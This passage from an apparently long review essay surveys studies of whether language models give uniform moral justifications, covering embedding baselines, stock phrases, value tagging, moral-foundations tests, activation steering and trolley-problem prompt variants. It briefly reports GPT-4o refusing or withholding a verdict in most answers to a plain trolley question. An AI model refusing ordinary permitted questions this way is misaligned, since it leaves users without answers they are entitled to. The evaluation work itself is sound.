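| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
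| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The floors averaged 0.61, and every model's answers to the same case were clearly more alike than its answers to unrelated ones.

### What a template would score

The noise test alone can't detect a model that gives every story the same list, as the researchers acknowledge, but their floors, which measure how alike the answers to unrelated stories are, help to detect one. If a model listed harm, fairness, honesty and respect for every story, its answers to unrelated stories would be as alike as its answers to one story with and without noise. Both scores would be 1 and the gap between them would be zero. None of the eight models comes close to that, so none of them gave every story the same list.

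A partial template is harder to rule out. A model might include the same few stock items in every list, which would match perfectly, and make its other items specific to the story. The floor would then depend on the share of stock items and on how well the specific items from unrelated stories happen to match, which is unknown. With a floor of 0.61, almost none of the list could be stock if the specific items match at 0.6, about 22% could be if they match at 0.5, and about 44% could be if they match at 0.3.

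The gap also doesn't rule out the possibility that the model is filling in a template. "Anika's duty to her family must be weighed against her own freedom" and "the nurse's duty to her patient must be weighed against her own freedom" follow the same pattern, but their embeddings differ because families and nurses are different topics. A model that wrote every item this way would still have a gap, because two lists about the Patels would both mention the Patels.

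For the same reason, a score above the floor is weak evidence that noise leaves the moral content of an answer unchanged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the interpretation of a score depends on the baseline. It re-examines *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a slogan or a product description, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

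Schaeffer and colleagues argued that answers to different questions are too easy a comparison. They instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20% and 32% of pairs scoring above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remained after this correction, but much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question.

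The equivalent baseline for MORPH-1K would be the score for two lists that pick out different moral features of the same story. One list might cover the burden on women and the other the father's wish to keep the family together, but both would mention Anika, her relatives and the ritual. If such lists typically scored 0.75, a score of 0.80 would be much less impressive than it seems when compared with a floor of 0.63.

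### How much of the 0.61 is moral

The floor of 0.61 isn't comparable with the 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*, so the difference between them doesn't show that moral answers are unusually repetitive. The two studies used different embedding models, which can give very different scores to the same pair of texts. *Artificial Hivemind* compared whole answers to all sorts of questions, while the MORPH-1K models were always following the same instruction to list moral features. Matching each feature to its closest counterpart also raises scores, because it keeps only the highest score from many comparisons. It's unclear from the MORPH-1K paper whether the floor used this matching rule. If it didn't, some of the gap between the floor and the noise scores could come from the difference in method.

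Some overlap between the lists for unrelated moral cases is also appropriate. Most of the stories combine two moral concerns, so stories with different combinations can still share one concern. For example, the list for a story about neglect and unfair pay should partly resemble the list for a story about neglect and disloyalty.

A non-moral task would help separate these causes. Researchers could give the same models the same 500 pairs of stories and ask them to list, say, everything that would matter to a film director. If those lists also scored about 0.6, the floor would mostly reflect the story-writer's style and the list format. If they scored 0.4, the models would be using much of the same material whenever they discuss morality.

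It would also help to know how similar a model's answers are when it sees the same story twice. Sampling alone would keep the score below 1, so without that figure it is unclear whether 0.85 means that noise made a small difference or none. However, the noisy and original lists of features differed significantly in length in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise type. The researchers think the models were dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral change.

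The paper includes a check that the measure can register failure. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model from 2024, scored much lower than the others, with several results near or below 0.61, the average floor for the eight larger models. But the paper gives no floor for the small model. The results also depend on a single embedding model, and another might produce different gaps.

The largest limitation for the claim about uniform justifications is that the models only had to list what mattered in each story, not decide what Anika should do or defend that decision. A model could name quite different features for the Patels' story and for Heinz's, then justify both verdicts with the same paragraph about balancing competing values.

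### Stock phrases and sentence patterns

Repeated wording is easier to interpret than an embedding score because anyone can see what has been repeated. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares model-written English with a human reference corpus. The phrase "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the models' text and 7 times per million in the human text. "A testament to the" appeared 163 times per million in the models' text and never in the human text. The phrase appeared mainly in text from models trained to follow instructions, including models from several companies, and the researchers suggest that it spreads when developers train one model on another's output.

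Models also share longer passages. Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. To look for repetition across moral dilemmas, researchers could count the phrases that occur in a model's answers to all six. This would pick up stock phrases like "both sides have a point" but not details specific to one dilemma, like "the druggist refused to wait for the money".

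Other repeated patterns have no fixed wording. "Property matters, but life matters more" and "Kindness matters, but honesty matters more" use different nouns but have identical grammar. A program can detect the shared pattern by replacing every word with its part of speech. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) uses the most common sequences of parts of speech in a collection as templates and reports the share of texts that contain at least one. The technique suits moral dilemmas because it can find the same sentence pattern in answers about different subjects.

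A count of shared patterns still needs a baseline, since some patterns are common in almost any English text. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measures how much sixteen models pick up the previous speaker's grammar by comparing each reply with the turn before it and with a turn from an unrelated conversation. The same could be done with dilemmas. If an answer about Heinz shares no more patterns with other answers about Heinz than with answers about the lifeboat, the dilemma has little effect on its grammar.

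### Hiding the subject of an answer

When researchers remove the identifying details, a reader has to match answers to dilemmas by their reasons alone. The invented answers about Heinz and the concert might then become:

> This is a hard case. [A]'s [thing] matters, but [B] will die without it, and nobody can undo that. [C] should take it.

> This is a hard case, with real claims on both sides. [A thing] matters to [B], but [C] turned down other help because [B] gave her word, and only [C] can release her from it. She should keep it.

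A reader who knew the six dilemmas could match both answers to their dilemmas, even without any mention of the druggist or the concert. If readers could easily match a model's answers before the masking but could only guess afterwards, the model would be reusing one answer and changing only the details.

It is hard to decide which words to hide. The word "promise" reveals which dilemma an answer is about, but the promise is also the reason for the verdict. Hiding the word could make a good answer look empty, while leaving it in would let a model pass by naming the topic. One solution is to use several dilemmas about the same topic. In one story a woman makes a promise freely, in another someone frightens her into it, and in a third the friend she made it to has already released her from it. The word "promise" then no longer identifies the story, so the reader has to rely on what the answer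 says about the promise.

A researcher could also put the names and objects from the concert story into the answer about Heinz and see which sentences still make sense. The main argument would fail because nobody will die without a concert ticket, but a sentence about respecting everyone's dignity would still make sense. The share of such sentences would be a rough measure of how much of the answer was boilerplate.

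### Answers in four steps

Answers can also follow the same order even when their content differs. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) report in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* that models "naturally" reason about moral cases in four steps. They collected 1,798 answers from six OpenAI models to cases from three established collections. Of these answers, 60.9% had four steps, 27.2% had five and 8.2% had three. A typical answer began by identifying the key moral issue, then considered intentions and context, then evaluated consequences and harms.

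However, much of this structure came from the prompt. The models could choose how many steps to take, but the instructions gave two to five as typical and included an example whose three steps had those labels. Of GPT-4o's 280 four-step answers, 261 reused them. Usually only the fourth step was the model's own. In a case about someone flushing a cat down the toilet, GPT-4o added a step about respect for life and the duty to do no harm. The study therefore shows that models copy a layout when they are given one, but it provides little evidence of the layout they would choose themselves.

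The number of steps is slightly better evidence, since it was not completely fixed for the models. It depended much more on the model than on the type of case. GPT-4o used four steps in 93.3% of its answers, and GPT-5 used five or more in 87.7%, while the share of four-step answers was between 58% and 63% in all three collections. This is uniformity across cases, but only in the length of the argument.

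A fixed layout doesn't necessarily make the reasoning worse. In a separate experiment with 100 cases, the six models' answers matched the collections' answers 60.8% of the time when the models reasoned in steps and could draw on any moral theory. The rate was 53.8% when they answered freely, and about the same when the researchers restricted them to one theory, with or without the steps.

### The same steps with different content

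For their main analysis, Huang and colleagues required GPT-5 and two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to answer in four steps. They based the steps on the labels in the earlier answers, rewording them to avoid favouring any moral theory. Most of those labels had come from the researchers' own example. Another model then divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step, according to how much the step relied on each theory.

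The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same theory throughout. All three models shifted towards utilitarianism at the third step, which asked them to consider multiple perspectives. The researchers concede that this wording may have prompted the models to discuss costs and benefits, so the order of theories may also be partly due to the layout.

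These changes can also be small shifts in emphasis, because the leading theory averaged only 36 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. It is unclear whether the changes made sense, since the scoring model rated nearly all of them unjustified, while human annotators accepted 94.4% of those they were shown. The scoring model's average score for justified changes was about 0.19 out of 1, but that includes answers with no change, which automatically got 1. Without those answers, the average is 0.03 or less.

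The researchers also studied the internal activity of Llama and Qwen using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from that activity. The probes predicted the mix of theories in each step from the activity at the end of that step, with errors 17% to 22% smaller than those of a baseline that used only the step's position. The activity therefore carried some information about a step's content as well as its position. This doesn't show that the theories influenced the verdict, because by the end of a step the model has already written the text whose mix of theories the probe predicts.

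One of the three collections, which sorts its cases by moral theory, shows most clearly that answers with the same structure can give different reasons. Every answer had the same four steps, but the leading theory in the last step varied with the type of case. All three models most often ended with duty-based reasoning in cases about duties and excuses (38% to 52% of answers) and with virtue-based reasoning in cases about character (38% to 67%). However, the models were asked whether an excuse was reasonable in the duty cases and whether a trait fit someone's behaviour in the character cases, so they could have produced this result by repeating the question's vocabulary.

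## Which values and theories the answers invoke

Researchers can also compare justifications by tagging each one with the values it mentions, such as honesty or autonomy, or with the ethical theory behind it. A person, a keyword list or another model can do the tagging. The invented answer about Heinz would get tags for life and property, and the one about the concert would get a tag for keeping promises. Identical tags for all six dilemmas would be more worrying than identical stages, because the values in an answer, unlike its stage, should depend on the dilemma's subject.

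Many of these studies compare models with one another, and similarity between models is easily mistaken for uniformity across dilemmas. Two models that both appeal to life in the Heinz dilemma and to promises in the concert dilemma are very alike, but neither is uniform. Models can also be uniform and have little in common, as when one appeals to rights in every dilemma and another to consequences. Kasat and colleagues' claim is about one model's answers to different dilemmas, so similarity between models neither supports nor undermines it.

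### Ten values in most of the answers

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with users of a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a parent of two can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. Models may have seen such posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 of them in neutral words and kept only the 1,618 that it never identified as coming from the forum. Each had about 32 human judgments. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

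A language model built for the purpose extracted 3,783 different value expressions from the reasons. Many were near-duplicates, such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers reduced the expressions to 60 values by grouping them by their embeddings, relabelling them with GPT-4o-mini and having five human annotators check the results.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
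|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people. The models' answers seldom included any others, while nearly two-thirds of people's mentions were of the other fifty values.

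However, this compares a crowd with models that each answered many times, so, like the human stage percentages, it doesn't show how wide a range of values any one person invokes. To test whether a model's range is narrower than a person's, researchers would need one commenter's replies to many different posts. The tagging may also widen the measured gap, because if the tagger mislabels casual comments more often than a model's tidy prose, its mistakes would spread the human tags over more values.

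Russo and colleagues also measured how varied the values were within each dilemma, using entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, a much smaller gap than the one between 35.2% and 81.6%. The paper doesn't estimate the mutual information between dilemma and value, but subtracting these averages from the overall entropy gives a rough figure. Based on the shares of the ten most common values, the overall entropy must be between 0.62 and 0.71 for models and between 0.90 and 0.97 for people. The mutual information is therefore roughly 0.16 to 0.25 for models and 0.33 to 0.40 for people.

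Both results are above zero, which suggests that the models' values depend on the dilemma, though less than people's do. The estimate assumes that the researchers scaled the entropy by the full list of 60 values and pooled the ten models throughout. Small samples also inflate both results, probably the human one more, so the real gap between people and models may be smaller.

Prompting appears able to widen the narrow range of values. In a further experiment, Russo and colleagues put a short list of values into each prompt, drawn at random from those that people tend to invoke on that topic. The share of the models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The average gap between the proportion of people and the proportion of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable also fell, from 22 percentage points with the best earlier method to 8. So the values in a prompt can influence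 a model's verdict as well as its vocabulary, but this doesn't show that the values a model names unprompted have the same influence.

### Consequences, duties and the size of the group

Samway and colleagues used a much coarser coding, but their dilemmas differed in controlled ways. In each of 640 vignettes, a self-driving car with failed brakes could save only one of two groups. The groups varied in age, gender, social status, fitness and size. A judge model tagged the answers of more than fifty models with 16 possible reasons. Half of the reasons were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and half were deontological, such as treating everyone as equals or obeying the law. The score for an answer is essentially:

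gap = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

C, D and O are the weighted counts of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons. The most prominent reason counts as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/3 and so on. If an answer mainly appeals to the number of lives and adds that everyone has equal worth, it scores (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about +0.33. Reversing the order of those two reasons gives about −0.33. The score therefore reflects which of the two reasons has priority, which a plain list of tags would not show.

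The average gap was +0.05 when the models reasoned before choosing and +0.23 when they chose first and explained afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe this as deontological reasoning followed by consequentialist explanation, but the reasoning before the choice was also slightly consequentialist on average, and deontological only by comparison. In vignettes with groups of unequal size, models also saved the larger group more often if they reasoned first (79% of the time) than if they chose first (64%). Reasons given before the choice predicted how often a model saved the larger group better than reasons given afterwards did. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations given afterwards are less informative about how the model decided.

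The mixture of reasons also varied with the case. Before the choice, the average gap was +0.36 when the groups differed in age and −0.14 when they differed in gender. In every model, the reasons were more consequentialist when one group was larger. This is partly automatic, because saving the most lives can't be a reason when both groups are the same size. Still, a good reasoner would change its reasons in this way, unlike a model that used one stock justification for every case.

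The effect of group size was stronger in models that did better on a general knowledge test. Their reasons were more consequentialist than other models' when the groups were unequal (a correlation of 0.43) and more deontological when the groups were equal (−0.63). These trends largely cancelled out when averaged over all the vignettes, and the overall correlation (−0.23) was not statistically significant.

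The coding counts protecting the vulnerable as deontological, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could defend it by its results. Checked against human annotation, the judge scored 0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Because every vignette is a version of the trolley problem, the results don't show what the models would say in dilemmas about a promise or a diagnosis.

### Similar priorities in different models

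Several studies use moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns and was developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. The usual six are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity and disgust). For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each foundation. For example, a manager discovers a security flaw in the company's software. The care option is to warn users at once and help them, the authority option is to follow directions from higher management, and the sanctity option is to halt all other projects until the software is clean.

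Nine models chose among the six actions. Care and fairness together made up 60% to 65% of the choices in seven of them, while loyalty never exceeded 6%. Claude 2 often declined to choose a single action, but when it did choose, it still picked care and fairness most often. The main exception was Llama 3 70B, which chose the authority option most often, in 37% of dilemmas. The researchers call the models' preferences "remarkably homogeneous", which is accurate for most of them.

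These totals cover only the actions the models chose, though, because the researchers didn't collect reasons. A model could choose to warn the users because the law requires it, and its choice would still count as care. The totals also don't show whether models agree about particular cases. Two models that each chose care in 30% of dilemmas could have done so in entirely different ones. No foundation accounted for more than 39% of any model's choices, so no model followed one value throughout. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the researchers shuffled the options and let the models' answers vary randomly.

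The preferences also shifted with the format of the question. GPT-4o accepted the sanctity action in 83% of dilemmas when it had to accept or reject one action at a time, but chose it in only 7% when it had to pick one of all six. Jotautaitė and colleagues regard this as inconsistency, but a sensible manager could approve of both halting other projects and warning users and still put the warning first. More surprisingly, GPT-4o accepted sanctity actions more often than fairness actions (83% against 68%) but chose fairness much more often in the six-way choice (33% against 7%). Even this could be consistent if the fairness action was the best one in many dilemmas and unacceptable in others, for instance where it committed the company to paying compensation it couldn't afford.

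*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about how similar models are. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence vignettes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same vignettes. The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less wrong. The largest difference was over loyalty.

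Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and that larger and more capable models were generally further from the American average. The wording of the models' explanations showed some of the same differences. For example, xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The two studies are compatible, because models can rank values in the same order and still differ in how strongly they prefer one to another. In Jotautaitė and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 chose care over fairness by 33% to 27%, and Claude 3.5 chose fairness over care by 37% to 28%, but both rarely chose loyalty. Both studies find that most models favour care and fairness over loyalty. The Reddit results partly fit this pattern, since care and well-being also ranked near the top. However, autonomy was by far the most common value in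 the Reddit answers, while its nearest equivalent, liberty, accounted for at most 19% of choices in the six-way format. Autonomy comes up constantly on the forum because so many of the disputes there are about what people owe their relatives and friends. The value a model favours most therefore depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers picked and which labels they allowed.

### Whether one model's reasons follow the case

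Each of Kirgis's vignettes is about one foundation, so the set can also be used to test whether a model's reasons change with the case. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 vignettes of this kind to six models, five times each, and asked for a rating and a one-sentence justification. They coded the 2,700 justifications by foundation and checked whether each matched the foundation of its vignette.

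The match rate ranged from 61.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76.4% for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. Judging from the percentages for individual foundations, care vignettes were the largest group, at about 30% of the set. A model that always appealed to care would therefore have matched only about 30% of the time, far less often than any of the six models did.

The ratings also varied from vignette to vignette. Oliver and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation with the vignettes as rows and the five repeats as columns, so a high value is evidence against a model rating every vignette alike. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

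The match rates are only approximate. The coding began with a keyword list, and the researchers kept the keyword label whenever it matched the vignette's intended foundation. The coding therefore relied on the same labels it was meant to be tested against. The reported figures also conflict, with the keywords said to be right 56% of the time but 1,903 of the 2,700 justifications, or about 70%, said to have passed this step. And a model can match a vignette about cheating by repeating the word "cheating", much as answers to questions about excuses and character traits could repeat the terms of the question.

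Matches were common for care and fairness (about 82%) but less so for loyalty (46%) and sanctity (32%). The models may have described loyalty and sanctity violations in terms of values they use more often, for example by calling disloyalty dishonest or a disgusting act harmful. That would be good evidence that a single model invokes a narrow range of values. But the keyword list may instead have missed the words models use for loyalty and disgust. Counting the labels given to the mismatched justifications would help decide between these explanations.

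Mahajan (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, used longer dilemmas in which two rules conflict. One was about revealing that someone has a contagious disease, another about reporting a company's safety violations, and the third about admitting bias in a hiring system without exposing trade secrets. Three open models answered each of them ten times. Mahajan counted words associated with five safety concerns and gave each concern's share of the total. These are the average shares for two of them:

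| Model and concern | Hiring bias | Safety violations | Contagious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, individual protection | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, collective welfare | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, individual protection | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3, collective welfare | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| QwQ, individual protection | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| QwQ, collective welfare | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

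All three models referred to collective welfare much more in the disease case than in the other two. These references varied more between dilemmas than between models, though the models did differ. But the measure is a word count, and an answer to a dilemma about public safety tends to use words about the public, whatever it argues. Some results also varied widely between runs. DeepSeek-R1's share for individual protection in the hiring case had a standard deviation of 0.36, which was larger than its average.

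Mahajan puts more weight on three recurring styles, which he calls rule-based conservatism, balanced integration and contextual pragmatism. He found them by scoring each answer against eleven ethical frameworks, based on keywords and on similarity to standard statements of each framework, and then grouping the answers' scores with an algorithm. When he left out the keywords, the new groups agreed only moderately with the old ones, at 0.475 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If the styles are real, a model can argue in a recognisable style and still raise different concerns from one dilemma to the next.

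### Values in real conversations

People rarely ask chatbots about trolley problems. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers tagged the values in real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They found that Claude expressed 3,307 different values, with an average of four value mentions per conversation. Practical and epistemic values were the most common. The researchers note that most frameworks for human values leave out values like "logical coherence" and "strategic thinking", which make sense for an assistant often used for intellectual work.

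The number of value labels depends heavily on how finely researchers divide them, so it is a poor measure of a model's range. Russo and colleagues began with 3,783 expressions and ended up with 60 values after merging those that meant much the same. The figure of 3,307 therefore need not conflict with the finding that ten values make up four-fifths of all mentions.

How uniform the answers look also depends on how finely their values are grouped. The Anthropic researchers arranged Claude's values in a hierarchy, with 266 groups near the bottom and five broad domains at the top (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal), and they say the values become specific to a context at the lower levels. Two conversations could therefore look identical by domain but quite different by individual value. For example, advice on a cover letter and advice on a leaking tap might both count as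 practical, although one is about making a good impression and the other is about preventing water damage.

Claude's repetition of whatever the user cares about probably doesn't fully explain why its values vary between conversations. The researchers found no values on the user's side in 54.9% of conversations and none on Claude's side in 1.4%, so in more than half of the conversations Claude expressed values when the user had stated none. The user's request may still have determined which values Claude expressed, as it should if the values are to suit the task.

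### Few values, weighed differently

A reasoner can use just ten values and still reason differently about different dilemmas. If each answer names one value that outweighs another, ten values allow 90 different combinations. Like the follower of Ross, a model could mention autonomy and care every time but favor autonomy in some cases and care in others.

Most of these codings don't record which value decided the verdict. For example, two answers about the parent who doesn't want to pay for the brother's degree might both say that family members should help one another and that the money is the parent's to spend, but reach opposite verdicts. Both would get tags for autonomy and family. Samway and colleagues come closest to recording the difference, since their score gives more weight to the more prominent reason. By that measure, every model's priorities changed with the case.

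A narrow range of values does harm when it leaves out the one that matters most in a case. Russo and colleagues list child welfare among the values that come up more often in people's responses than in models', and the two children's needs may be the parent's strongest reason to refuse. An answer based only on autonomy could reach the right verdict and miss that reason. The omission would be easier to detect in a version of the dilemma where the person had no children, because an answer based on the children's needs would have to change, while one based on autonomy could stay the same.

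## Experiments that change one fact in a dilemma

Taking the two children out of the story about the brother's degree changes only one fact. Researchers ran several experiments of this kind in 2026, using changes only some of which ought to matter. Most recorded only the models' verdicts, so the results are evidence about whether models respond to the facts of a case, but only indirect evidence about whether the models' justifications do.

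### From hostages to your own family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built their test from MoralChoice, a published collection of short dilemmas. They used the cases where neither option is clearly right. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them. GPT-4o drafted up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. The consequentialist variant adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variant adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help. The relational variant replaces the hostages with "your family".

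The finished set, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base scenarios with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variants. In every scenario, exactly one of the two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as the rule against killing. Sauter and Schirmer put each question to 22 models 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repeats. The share of answers that choose the rule-breaking act estimates the probability that the model will choose it, and the effect of a variant is the change in that probability:

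shift = P(rule-breaking act | variant) − P(rule-breaking act | base case)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers when he is holding strangers and in 21 of 60 when he is holding its family. The shift is 35% − 25% = 10 percentage points, although the model still usually refuses. A model that went from 27 to 33 answers would have the same shift, but its usual verdict would change.

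Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule in all three kinds of variant, mostly by 5 to 15 points. On average, consequentialist variants had the largest effect, followed by emotional and then relational ones. Some models departed from this order, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded least to the consequentialist variants. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. In the base cases, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rule, but those that kept to it most consistently shifted about as much as the rest.

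A model that gave the same verdict whatever the facts would have a shift of zero, so these models were responding to something in the variants. The right size for a shift is less clear. Someone who thinks that every life counts equally would want no relational shift, and mentioning the hostages' terror adds little for a reader who already knows that a gang kidnapped them. The smaller shifts in newer closed models could therefore mean that they apply their principles more consistently or that they are less sensitive to the details of the case.

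Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no irrelevant changes for comparison. All their variants push the model towards breaking the rule, so a model that became slightly more willing to break rules whenever a story got longer would look sensitive to the story's content. This concern applies least to the relational variants, which are on average only a word or two longer than the base scenarios, while the others add ten words or more.

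### People and models on the same cases

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw only one version of a scenario, so nobody could compare versions. Their responses shifted by 12.2 points on relational variants, 10.5 on emotional ones and 8.3 on consequentialist ones, which is the reverse of the models' order.

People clearly responded to all three kinds of change, but it is less certain which kinds mattered more. If everyone answered all 20 scenarios, about 33 people saw each version. The margin of error on the gap between two kinds of variant would then be roughly 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap between relational and consequentialist variants.

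Sauter and Schirmer report that models that agreed with people about the base cases did not necessarily shift in the same scenarios as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model derived from Mistral 7B, matched the human verdict in only 35% of base cases, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for consequentialist variants and 0.61 for emotional ones. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Sauter and Schirmer list three correlations for the best-matched model from each of six companies, and only three of these 18 are that high. The data therefore can't establish which models share people's sensitivities, and there is little evidence that most of them do.

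### Steering the shift

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to control the shift in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and subtracted the activity for the base case from the activity for its variant. They then averaged these differences over 106 scenarios, giving more weight to those where the variant had made rule-breaking more likely and none to those where it had made it less likely. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activity while it answered other dilemmas:

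new activity = old activity + α × direction

After each addition they rescaled the activity to its original size. They tried values of α from −5 to 5 on 32 scenarios they had left out of the averaging. At −5 the average shift fell to zero or below for all three kinds of variant, and positive values made it larger. At its strongest setting, steering amplified the shift more than a written instruction to emphasise the relevant factor did. An instruction to ignore the factor reduced the shift more than steering did, but only for consequences. Steering lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

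It isn't clear that the direction represents attention to context. The researchers built it from cases in which the variant increased rule-breaking, so it may partly represent a general willingness to break rules. The shifts below zero fit that interpretation, because if the model had only lost its sensitivity to family ties, it would give the same verdicts for relatives and strangers, and the shift would be zero. Applying the family direction to variants that differ only in their consequences could help test this. If it changed those verdicts just as much, it would have little to do with families.

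### The lever and the footbridge

An older pair of this kind is the trolley case and its footbridge variant, where saving five people means pushing a man to his death. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models approved of both sacrifices more often than GPT-4o did. They concluded that reasoning had made the model more utilitarian.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt. The original prompt told the model that it knew the problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. He also tried reversing the order of "yes" and "no", describing the case in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible. He put each version to each model 100 times. These are the percentages of answers that said yes:

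| Case and model | Original | Options reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Push, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

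GPT-4o's 14% on the lever is weak evidence of a principled objection to killing, because 69% of its answers to that prompt were refusals or gave no clear verdict. Once Himmelreich described the case, it always answered yes, so counting the refusals as moral opinions would have led to the opposite conclusion about the model's view. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, gave steady answers on the lever under every prompt, but their answers on the push varied a great deal.

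When the prompt described the case, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed the man. Switching from the lever to the push reversed the verdict more completely than any other change in these studies. Many philosophers consider that difference relevant, though a strict utilitarian wouldn't. But both cases are famous enough to recognize from a description, so the model may simply have learned both answers.

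Himmelreich treats his prompts as equivalent, but "should I?" and "is it permissible?" are different questions. Staying home from a party is permissible, but that doesn't mean you should do it. GPT-4o-mini could answer that pushing is permissible (92%) and still advise against it without contradicting itself. Himmelreich hesitates to draw conclusions from its answers, because on the trolley problem it kept answering "yes" when he swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

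He also happened to find that GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. He suspects that OpenAI had changed safety filters that operate outside the model. Researchers who test a base case one week and its variant the next could mistake a change like this for moral sensitivity, so they should run both in the same session.

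### Retelling the same quarrel

A model should also give the same verdict when nothing relevant changes. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in up to eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

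| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Changing a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Removing a minor sentence | 7.9% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Friends say the narrator did the right thing | 9.1% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Other party has behaved this way before | 10.6% |
| Narrator denies doing anything wrong | 11.0% |
| Friends say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
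| Narrator admits a habit of behaving this way | 12.1% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |

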